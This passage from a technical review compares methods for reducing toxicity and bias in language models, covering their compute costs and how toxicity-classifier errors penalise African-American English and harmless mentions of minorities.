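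One test asks questions that the context does not answer. For instance, an office worker who jogs shares a room with one who uses a wheelchair, and the model has to say which of them is productive. The *bias-free score* is the percentage of answers that do not follow the stereotype. An answer counts as bias-free if the model says it cannot know, refuses, or names the person whom the stereotype disfavours. These are averages over the six open models:

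| Method | How it works | Bias-free score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.8 |
| Warning | The prompt mentions the type of bias | 63.9 |
| Self-correction | The model reviews and rewrites its answer | 79.0 |
| Rewritten question | The model first removes bias from the question | 84.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | The model reasons about avoiding bias before it answers | 85.5 |
| Ordinary finetuning | Training on answers that contradict stereotypes | 51.4 |
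| DPO | Training on pairs of such answers and stereotyped ones | 58.0 |
| Task vector | Training a biased copy and subtracting the change in its weights | 71.3 |

When the researchers trained four of the models with the fourth method, a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, those models' average score fell from 58.0 to 44.2.

In a second test, with open conversations of five turns, step-by-step reasoning raised the average from 72.2 to 96.2. The simple warning did much better than in the first test, reaching 92.0, while ordinary finetuning reached only 74.8. A judge model and two safety classifiers labeled which answers were biased, and their combined labels matched human checks in 94% of cases.

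The difference between prompting and training is large, but the set-up favours prompting. The trained models learned from sentence pairs from StereoSet, such as a description of a physicist as a young woman, but were tested on questions about two people. A prompt applies directly to the test question, whereas the trained models had to transfer what they had learned to a different task. Training did better in Borchers and colleagues' experiment, where the model was trained on the same kind of text it then had to write.

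The score also has no penalty for excessive caution. The right answer to every question in the first test is that the context does not say, so a model that always refused would score 100, as would one that always favoured the person in the wheelchair. A model that picked one of the two people at random would score 50, which is close to the average without any method. Xu and colleagues left out questions that the context does answer, which would show whether a prompt makes the model needlessly evasive.

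The description of the task vector, the best of the training methods, is also inconsistent. One passage says the copy learns biased answers, but another says it learns answers that contradict stereotypes. Subtracting those should make the model *more* biased.

This comparison leaves out guided decoding. Si and colleagues' 2026 comparison, described earlier, includes decoding methods but no training. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) covers both for toxicity. Its method estimates which parts of the training data make a model toxic and suppresses their influence during training. The paper compares this method with filtered training data, DPO and RAD, the decoding method that scores the most likely next words with a small reward model. On four models, filtering and DPO lowered the usual toxicity measures by a factor of 1.8 at most. RAD was the strongest of the three alternatives and did about as well as the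 new method on most models.

This fits the older results, in which decoding reduced toxicity more than training on clean text did. But *IF-GUIDE* gives no perplexity for RAD, because RAD rules out part of the vocabulary. The comparison therefore shows how much RAD reduced toxicity but not how it affected fluency.

### What each method needs

Methods with similar results can differ greatly in the storage and time they need. The following table gives figures for GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), with each number stored in two bytes. The times per output come from Liu and colleagues, except those for instructions, prefixes and rejection sampling.

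| Method | Labelled text | Extra storage | Time per output | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | None | None | About 1× | Text only |
| Finetuning on clean documents | Scores for 7.5 million documents | 1.5 GB | 1× | Weights |
| Learned prefix, 10 positions | Toxic and clean comments | 2 MB | About 1.3× | Weights |
| PPLM | Toxic and clean comments | 5 KB | 270× | Weights and gradients |
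| GeDi | Toxic and clean comments | 0.7 GB | 2.9× | Word probabilities |
| DExperts, small experts | 1.6 million comments | 0.5 GB | 2.0× | Word probabilities |
| DExperts, large experts | 1.6 million comments | 3.1 GB | 3.6× | Word probabilities |
| Rejection sampling | Whatever the classifier needs | The classifier | Up to 4× | Text only |

**Labelled data.** Finetuning on clean documents needs no human labels, but it requires scoring a large corpus to keep 2% of it. Training on the model's own text requires only about 200,000 scores. Most other methods learn from human-labelled comments and usually need both toxic and clean examples. Niu and colleagues use only toxic comments, and DExperts can work with a few hundred labelled comments.

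**Storage.** A finetuned model replaces the original, so it takes up extra space only if the operator keeps both. For ten attributes, such as toxicity and several kinds of bias, separate finetuned copies would take up 15 GB and separate prefixes 20 MB. For a model with 70 billion parameters, each finetuned copy would take up 140 GB. Small experts or classifiers can stay the same size even if the base model is larger.

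PPLM takes little storage but a lot of memory to run, because computing gradients takes far more memory than generating text. For Nvidia's 530-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues needed 16 graphics cards to generate text and 280 for the backward passes that compute gradients. Finetuning needs the 280 cards only during training, while PPLM would need them for as long as the service runs.

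**Latency.** At PPLM's speed in Liu and colleagues' test, a 300-token answer would take more than six minutes. Rejection sampling can generate its candidates at the same time, so the user need not wait four times as long, but the service cannot show any words until a whole answer has passed. Some prompting methods are also slow, because self-correction and rewriting the question both run the model at least twice, and step-by-step reasoning makes it write far more than the answer.

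Reported slowdowns depend heavily on the code. *Goodtriever* (2023) measured DExperts at 0.19 seconds per continuation with the original code and 0.033 seconds with its own. The studies in this report give slowdowns of between 22 and 270 times for PPLM. Small reported speed differences between methods may therefore be due more to the code than to the methods themselves.

Anyone who can prompt a model can add an instruction or reject an output. Finetuning requires access to the weights or a vendor that offers finetuning as a service. Borchers and colleagues used such a service to finetune GPT-3, and their experiments cost $362.84 in total, including generating more than 12,000 advertisements. Reweighting requires the probabilities of the next words, and many services return only a few of these or none.

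A developer who switches to a new base model has to repeat the finetuning or train a new prefix. Experts and guiding models can be reused, but only with a base model that splits text into the same tokens. When Saglam and Kalogerias moved from GPT-2 to newer models, they dropped GeDi, DExperts and two steering methods from their comparison because each would have needed retraining. They kept RAD and one other decoding method.

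### When finetuning becomes cheaper than decoding

Finetuning has a one-off cost, and guided decoding adds a cost to every output. Let F be the cost of finetuning, D the cost of preparing the decoding method (for example by training its experts), and c the ordinary cost of one output. If decoding costs k times as much per output, the totals after n outputs are

finetuning: F + n × c

guided decoding: D + n × k × c

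They are equal when

n = (F − D) / ((k − 1) × c)

Beyond this number of outputs, finetuning takes less total compute. If D is larger than F, it takes less from the first output. This is true of Wang and colleagues' version of DExperts, because its expert is the model finetuned on clean documents and its anti-expert has to be trained as well.

Liu and colleagues' measurements can be used to compare DExperts with finetuning on clean documents by time on one graphics card. Training the two large experts for DExperts took 16.2 hours, at about 1,750 tokens per second. Liu and colleagues don't give the time for finetuning, but it involved three passes over 63 million tokens, which would take about 30 hours at the same speed. DExperts therefore saves about 14 hours of training but adds 0.24 seconds to each continuation, so it would take more time overall after about 210,000 continuations. Their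 evaluation exceeded that number, with 25 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts.

The small experts took three hours to train and added 0.09 seconds. Their break-even point is about 1.1 million continuations, compared with 4,300 for PPLM.

These figures are for a program that generates one continuation at a time, which uses a graphics card inefficiently. A busy service processes many requests together, so each output takes less computing time and the break-even point is higher. Counting arithmetic instead of time gives an upper estimate of that point. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating one, because the backward pass takes about twice as much as the forward pass. By this count, finetuning takes as much arithmetic as generating 571 million tokens, and training the large experts takes as much as generating 306 million. DExperts with large experts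 runs three models of equal size, so each token it generates takes two extra tokens' worth of arithmetic. The break-even point is then 132 million tokens, or 6.6 million continuations of 20 tokens.

The size of the base model cancels out of this calculation if the decoding method runs that same model several times. Self-debiasing, for example, runs it twice and needs no preparation, so k is 2 and D is 0. Finetuning a model on its own text means generating up to 200,000 documents of 1,000 tokens and training on 50,000 of them three times. That is at most 200 million + 3 × 150 million = 650 million tokens' worth of work, which is also the break-even point. A service that writes a million answers of 300 tokens a day would reach it in just over two days. A small website that writes a thousand a day would need about six years, and would probably have changed its model long before then.

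Unlike the other slow methods, rejection sampling has a k that depends on how often the model's outputs fail the check. If 5% fail, k is about 1.05, and the same finetuning would save compute overall only after 13 billion tokens, not counting the classifier's own compute. On prompts where nearly every output fails, k is close to 4.

An operator can also use slow decoding once, on the training data, instead of for every output. *Detoxification for LLM* does this by prompting a model to rewrite toxic training texts while keeping their meaning. The method generates several versions of each text at different temperatures and picks the best. This takes a lot of computation per text, but a model trained on the rewritten texts then runs at its normal speed.

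## Classifier errors and their effect on minority dialects and topics

The comparisons so far mostly treat the toxicity classifier's score as correct. But classifiers make systematic errors, and many detoxification methods learn from the same kind of classifier that is later used to evaluate them. The two most important errors here are high scores for harmless sentences that mention certain groups and high scores for text in African-American English. Hartmann and colleagues recount that "I am a gay man" was classified as toxic in Jigsaw's own early tests. Welbl and colleagues found that 27.9% of tweets in African-American English scored above 0.5 on Perspective API, compared with 15.4% of tweets in White-aligned English, the variety associated with white Americans. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in toxicity, since the two sets of tweets also differ in content.

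### Where the errors come from

Toxicity classifiers learn from comments that people have labelled. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways this training goes wrong.

One cause of classifier errors is annotation bias. Many annotators don't know African-American English well and mistake harmless phrases for rude ones. The classifier then learns these wrong labels.

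A second cause of these errors is sampling bias, which can occur even if every label is right. Abusive comments often target minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" are more common in toxic comments than in harmless ones. Suppose a dataset has 100 comments with the word "gay", 60 of them abusive, while only 10% of the other comments are abusive. A classifier can lower its training loss by treating "gay" as a sign of abuse, even though the insults around the word are what make the comments abusive. Adding harmless comments about gay people to the dataset would reduce this bias, but more careful annotation would not.

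Perspective API publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude and likely to make someone leave a discussion, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that the annotation instructions accepted either condition alone. Jigsaw also did not document who the annotators were, so outsiders can measure the API's bias against a dialect but cannot establish its cause.

### How one error affects both the method and its score

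Suppose a classifier gives a sentence a 40% probability of being non-toxic if the next word is "gay" and 95% if it is "tall". Guided decoding at strength 1 then multiplies the probability of "gay" relative to "tall" by 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42. At strength 5, the factor is 0.42^5, or about 0.013. The model then rarely mentions gay people, and if a classifier with the same bias scores the output, this counts as an improvement.

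Finetuning has the same problem, because the classifier removes harmless documents about gay people before training. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used Perspective API to filter training data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. A model trained on the filtered text and then scored with the same API gets a better score for avoiding harmless text that the API wrongly flags.

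Using a different classifier for the evaluation helps less than it seems to, because two classifiers with similar training data can agree by making the same mistakes. PPLM, DExperts and RAD all learn from online comments that people labelled for toxicity, much as Perspective API does. Detoxify, which Saglam and Kalogerias used to check their results, learned from datasets that Jigsaw released for public competitions.

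### Four methods on GPT-2

Xu and colleagues tested how this affects a language model. They applied four methods to GPT-2 medium: finetuning on non-toxic comments, PPLM, GeDi, and output filtering (rejection sampling with ten candidates). All four used the same labelled comments. The researchers left out comments that between 10% and 50% of annotators had called toxic, to reduce the influence of annotator disagreement.

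They then measured perplexity on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, on versions of the same tweets in African-American English, and on 1,000 harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. They excluded output filtering from this test because it does not change the model's word probabilities.

Perplexity rose on all the harmless tweets, but more on those in the minority dialect or on minority topics. PPLM multiplied it by 2.1 on White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minorities. Stronger detoxification widened the gap. Perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English without detoxification, and almost 400 times as high with GeDi at the strongest setting tested.

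A few extreme values can dominate perplexity, because it depends on the average logarithm of the token probabilities. If a method makes one token in five ten billion times less likely and leaves the rest alone, perplexity rises by a factor of 100. GeDi may therefore have produced that ratio by making a limited set of words typical of the dialect far less likely, rather than by making every word hundreds of times less likely. A model that almost never uses those words still can't write the dialect.

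Some of the increase may come from the type of text rather than the toxicity labels, because the methods learned from comments on news sites and were tested on tweets. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this for the general rise in perplexity, but it could also affect the gap if the comments contained little African-American English. A model finetuned on unfiltered comments would show how much of the gap comes from the toxicity labels. This objection is weaker for GeDi, because style common to its toxic and non-toxic text mostly cancels out.

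Crowdworkers also compared each method's text with GPT-2's. The prompts were the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect, and three people judged each pair of continuations. All four methods made the text less toxic but usually lowered its quality, more so for African-American English. The difference between dialects was largest for staying on topic, where raters preferred GeDi's text only half as often for African-American English prompts as for White-aligned ones. One GeDi continuation began "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". The sample is small, but the ratings agree with the perplexity results and do not depend on a toxicity classifier.

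Xu and colleagues expect prompts and control tokens to cause similar problems. This seems likely for control tokens, because their labels often come from a classifier. It is less certain for prompts written as instructions, which don't require labelled comments, although the model may have learned similar associations from its training text.

A chatbot with these problems would work less well for people who write in the dialect and might push them to change how they write. It might also avoid whole subjects. Xu and colleagues mention Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which would discuss Christianity but not Islam.

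### Human ratings after strong detoxification

In the DeepMind study, Welbl and colleagues sharply lowered toxicity scores by filtering the training documents and the model's outputs. They tested three training filters, which left 22%, 57% and 85% of the documents. They also combined filtering with PPLM.

To check these scores, they had people rate 300 continuations for each method, with at least three raters per text. They oversampled continuations with high Perspective API scores, then weighted the ratings to correct for this. Average human toxicity ratings dropped roughly in line with the API's scores, so the methods did reduce toxicity. Raters also found the text almost as grammatical, comprehensible and consistent with the prompt as before.

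The high scores were much less reliable. Among continuations that scored above 0.75, people judged far fewer to be toxic than the scores predicted, and this gap grew with stronger detoxification. After the strongest interventions, most of the texts that the API rated as probably toxic were false positives.

This can happen even if the classifier is no worse than before. Suppose it detects 90% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones:

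| Per 1,000 outputs | Toxic texts | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before detoxification | 100 | 90 | 18 | 17% |
| After detoxification | 10 | 9 | 20 | 69% |

Detoxification removes most of the real insults, but the wrongly flagged texts remain. Optimising the score further would then mostly remove harmless text.

The false positives include a description of a spicy beer, which scored 0.90, and an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons, which scored 0.95. Several examples contain words, such as "spiciness" and "bassoon", that have a slur or swearword inside them, which may have caused the high scores.

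Other classifier errors involve text about minorities. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the original model's outputs with toxicity scores above 0.5, but in only 0.7% of all its outputs. After the strictest training filter, it appeared in 30.2% of the high-scoring outputs. For "Muslim", the share rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. In a rough check of 50 high-scoring outputs, one of the researchers judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

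Human ratings are also imperfect. Agreement between the raters was only fair, at 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The instructions left unclear whether quoting an insult, using sarcasm or being rude about Nazis counts as toxic. Raters also weren't asked to consider the writer's race or dialect. Welbl and colleagues defend this omission on the grounds that a language model has no identity, so it cannot reclaim a slur as a member of a group might.

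### Losses by group and dialect

Removing 78% of the documents made the model worse in general. It predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third its size, with 417 million parameters. Its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Its average loss rose by 0.17 on the least toxic documents (multiplying perplexity by about 1.2) and by 0.90 on the most toxic ones (multiplying it by about 2.5), though the increase on toxic documents is largely intended.

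Filtering can increase a language model's loss more for some social groups than for others. Welbl and colleagues measured this using Wikipedia sentences about actors and about Americans of different ethnic backgrounds. Before filtering, the model predicted sentences about women and men equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, it was worse on those about women. The original model did better on sentences about Hispanic Americans (3.46) than on those about European Americans (3.68), but filtering hurt its predictions most on sentences about Hispanic Americans. Detoxification can therefore create a disadvantage that the original model did not have.

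On tweets, the original model already had a higher loss for African-American English than for White-aligned English (5.53 compared with 4.77), and filtering widened the gap. Only 0.07% of the original training documents were in African-American English. Some of the damage may come from training on less text, which could matter more for a rare dialect. Training a model on a random 22% of the documents would separate this effect from the classifier's bias.

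Welbl and colleagues also used the tweets as prompts:

| Model | Toxicity probability, African-American English | Toxicity probability, White-aligned English | Human rating, African-American English | Human rating, White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72% | 59% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Strictest training filter | 22% | 14% | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Perspective API's scores suggest that the model responds more toxically to African-American English, while the human ratings show no clear difference. The researchers take this as a sign that automatic scores are unreliable. But toxicity probability is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic. If every prompt carried the same risk, toxicity probabilities of 72% and 59% would mean that only 5.0% and 3.5% of individual continuations were toxic. The human ratings cover 100 texts per model and dialect, which is too few to detect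 such a small difference.

Filtering also made the model's internal states slightly less useful for recognising toxicity. A classifier trained on them scored 0.73 instead of 0.78 on a combined measure of precision and recall. This could weaken methods such as self-debiasing, which rely on the model's ability to recognise toxic text.

### Why a small loss gap does not show fairness

Losses by group can reveal unfairness, but they cannot rule it out. Welbl and colleagues prove this for output filtering. Suppose a model writes a document x with probability p(x), and the filter accepts it with probability c(x). If the filter rejects the document, the model starts again. The probability that the user receives x is

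p′(x) = p(x) × c(x) / Z

where Z is the average acceptance rate. Let e be the lowest acceptance probability that the filter gives to any document. Since c(x) is at least e and Z is at most 1, p′(x) is at least e × p(x). Taking minus the logarithm and dividing by the number of tokens, n, gives

new loss per token ≤ old loss per token − ln(e) / n

Suppose half of a model's documents are about women, and a biased filter accepts all documents about men but only 1% of those about women. About 1% of the documents users receive are then about women. But for a document of 500 tokens, the loss per token can rise by at most ln(100) / 500, or about 0.009. Perplexity would rise by less than 1%, which readers could easily miss in a table of results.

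The increase is small because the penalty applies once per document, and the loss averages it over all 500 tokens. Guided decoding can penalise many words in the same document, so the same bias raises perplexity much more. This complicates comparisons between methods. GeDi's very high perplexity on African-American English shows that it harms the dialect, but an output filter could suppress the dialect just as much while barely changing perplexity.

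In the study, choosing the best of four outputs raised the loss by at most 0.09 to 0.13 for every group tested. These similar figures don't show that the filter treated the groups equally. Counting how often each group appears before and after filtering would test this more directly.

Similar caution applies to filtered training data. A new model trained to imitate the filtered outputs perfectly would inherit both the filter's bias and the filter's small effect on the loss.

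### Scores from different years

Perspective API's errors also change over time, because Jigsaw retrained the classifier without letting users choose a version. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts in 2023, the number of toxic prompts almost halved, and only 232 prompts changed from non-toxic to toxic. Some of the changes corrected obvious mistakes. The score for a sentence about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Many of the prompts no longer rated toxic contained words such as "black" and "white". The newer version also detected some swearwords that the older one had missed.

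Such corrections are welcome, but they make old and new results incomparable. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark then about six months old. The share of outputs rated toxic changed for 13 models, and 24 positions in the ranking changed as a result. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place with the same outputs. Rescoring also lowered the expected maximum toxicity of UDDIA, the method that combines detoxification with debiasing, from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of its publication.

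Rescoring only the outputs makes models look safer than they would if prompts and outputs were scored with the same version. Many studies still use the 2020 labels to decide which prompts are toxic. Under the 2023 version, fewer prompts count as toxic, but those prompts are harsher and lead models to produce more toxic text.

The results for LTLA, the method that looks ahead with a hidden Markov model, show how misleading a mixed table can be. Yidou-Weng and colleagues list several detoxified versions of GPT-2 Large with a higher toxicity probability than GPT-2 Large itself. Many of these rows also appear in the earlier TRACE paper, where Weng and colleagues explain in an appendix that they took the results for PPLM, finetuning on clean documents, GeDi and DExperts from Liu and colleagues. The base model's row does not come from there:

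| Method | Toxicity probability, Liu and colleagues (2021) | Toxicity probability in the LTLA table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 52.0% | 25.4% |
| PPLM | 51.8% | 51.8% |
| Finetuning on clean documents | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 21.7% |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| LTLA | – | 1.5% |

In the original test, none of these methods made GPT-2 more toxic. The base model most likely scored lower in the later papers because Perspective API had been retrained, since those papers used the same kind of prompts, sampling and number of continuations. Deng and Raffel's 2023 results support this explanation, with GPT-2 Large at 25.7%, almost the same as in the LTLA table, but GeDi at only 5.5%.

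Comparing percentage reductions does not solve the problem. GeDi lowered toxicity probability by 58% in Liu and colleagues' results and by 79% in Deng and Raffel's. LTLA's reduction of 94% may still be the largest in the table, but its lead over GeDi and DExperts is probably smaller than the table suggests. (The FUDGE row, which also looks worse than the base model, comes from a different study, from 2022.)

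According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective API scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its published documentation does not mention. If Yidou-Weng and colleagues submitted their 1,000-token continuations whole, the scores cover only about the first tenth of each text. That would explain why GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity was no higher for these long texts (0.369) than for short ones (0.385).

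### What replaces Perspective API

Perspective API is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw will switch it off after 31 December. Jigsaw considered requests for access or higher quotas only until February, and it offers no help with moving to another tool. Nobody will be able to rescore old outputs with the API after the shutdown, so Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores to compare a new classifier with the old one, but not to score a new model's output.

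Any direct replacement would have similar problems. Detoxify is open, so researchers can keep using the same version, but according to its documentation, it rates swearing as toxic whatever the intent and may be biased against vulnerable minorities. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the model behind it, as Jigsaw did. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open models that take a written policy as part of their input, so researchers can define toxicity for their own purpose. However, the results then depend on the policy's wording, which papers would have to publish.

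Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, and otherwise open classifiers with fixed versions. Website operators seem to be moving towards general-purpose language models. In the forum thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*, users of a moderation plugin discuss replacing it with such models, and one says Gemini Flash 2.0 was not good enough for their community.

### Better labels

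Telling annotators which dialect a text is in, or recruiting annotators who speak it, can reduce annotation bias. Showing them the conversation and who is speaking to whom would also help them distinguish an insult from a joke between friends. Hartmann and colleagues want scores to show how much people disagree, instead of reducing their judgments to a single label.

These proposals address known causes, but they cost more, and some require personal information about speakers and annotators. The work may also be distressing. In the DeepMind study, 62% of annotators said at some point that it affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic text. Better labels don't correct sampling bias unless the dataset also includes enough harmless text about the groups that abusers target.

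Researchers documented both kinds of bias in 2018 and 2019, but Hartmann and colleagues concluded in 2026 that there was still no available classifier that both has a clear definition of what it measures and lets researchers repeat a measurement with the same version. They propose requirements for a successor but do not test one.

### Causal scores for words

Madhavan and Wadhawan (2023), in *Causal ATE Mitigates Unintended Bias in Controlled Text Generation*, try to correct sampling bias without new labels. They ask how much a word changes a sentence's toxicity score, instead of how often it appears in toxic sentences. For each sentence with the word, a program replaces the word with plausible alternatives and runs the classifier again. The word's score is

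causal score = average of [toxicity of the original sentence − average toxicity after replacement]

Suppose a toxicity classifier gives "The gay couple next door are idiots" a score of 0.95, and replacing "gay" with "old" lowers it to 0.93. The difference is only 0.02 because "idiots" makes the sentence toxic either way. A score based on how often each word appears in toxic sentences would have attributed the toxicity to both "gay" and "idiots".

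The toxicity score for "gay" fell from 0.47 to 0.17 with a simple logistic regression classifier, and from 1.00 to 0.20 with a small neural network. The results were less consistent for other words. With one network, the score for "African" rose from 0.00 to a causal score of 0.16. Madhavan and Wadhawan also prove that the causal score of a word merely associated with toxicity cannot exceed 0.25 if the replacement words are less toxic than the rest of the sentence and toxic sentences containing the word also contain a more toxic word.

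The causal method still relies on the classifier it is meant to correct. If the classifier gives "I am a gay man" a toxicity score of 0.60 and "I am a tall man" 0.10, the method correctly attributes the 0.50 difference to the word "gay", but that difference is the classifier's error, not evidence of toxicity. The method therefore works best when other words in the sentence explain the toxicity, and worst for the harmless sentences that cause the most concern.

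The method rates a sentence by combining the scores of its words, for example by taking the highest, so it ignores negation. TRACE's fixed word weights have the same limitation. Dialect is also harder to handle than a single identity word, because it involves grammar and spelling across a sentence. The main experiments test word scores rather than generated text, so they do not show that a language model guided by these scores would write better about minorities.

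### Language models as judges

A large language model can read a whole conversation and follow a detailed definition of toxicity, so it might avoid many of the simpler errors. Researchers can also use one to check results from Perspective API. Weng and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to rate outputs from Gemma 2B for non-toxicity. The average rating was 4.39 for the original model, 4.65 after DPO and 4.69 with TRACE. Perspective API gave the same order, although the GPT-4o mini ratings for DPO and TRACE are very close.

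An automatic judge can agree with people on most texts and still make far more errors on some dialects than on others. In BiasFreeBench, the automatic labels matched human checks in 94% of cases. A judge could reach about the same figure on a test where 5% of the texts are in African-American English, even if it got 40% of those wrong and only 4% of the others. A useful test has to report errors separately for each dialect and group.

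There is reason to expect such differences, because Mire and colleagues found bias against African-American English in reward models, and Kondapally and colleagues found it in chat models. Neither group measured toxicity judgements directly, but a model with this bias could easily make the same mistakes as an older classifier.

Telling the judge which dialect a text uses may not help, although human annotators are given this information to prevent misunderstandings. In Kondapally and colleagues' experiments, naming the dialect often made the models' ratings more unequal. Before using such an instruction in a toxicity evaluation, researchers would need to test it on matched texts in both dialects and check the judge's errors against ratings from people who speak them.
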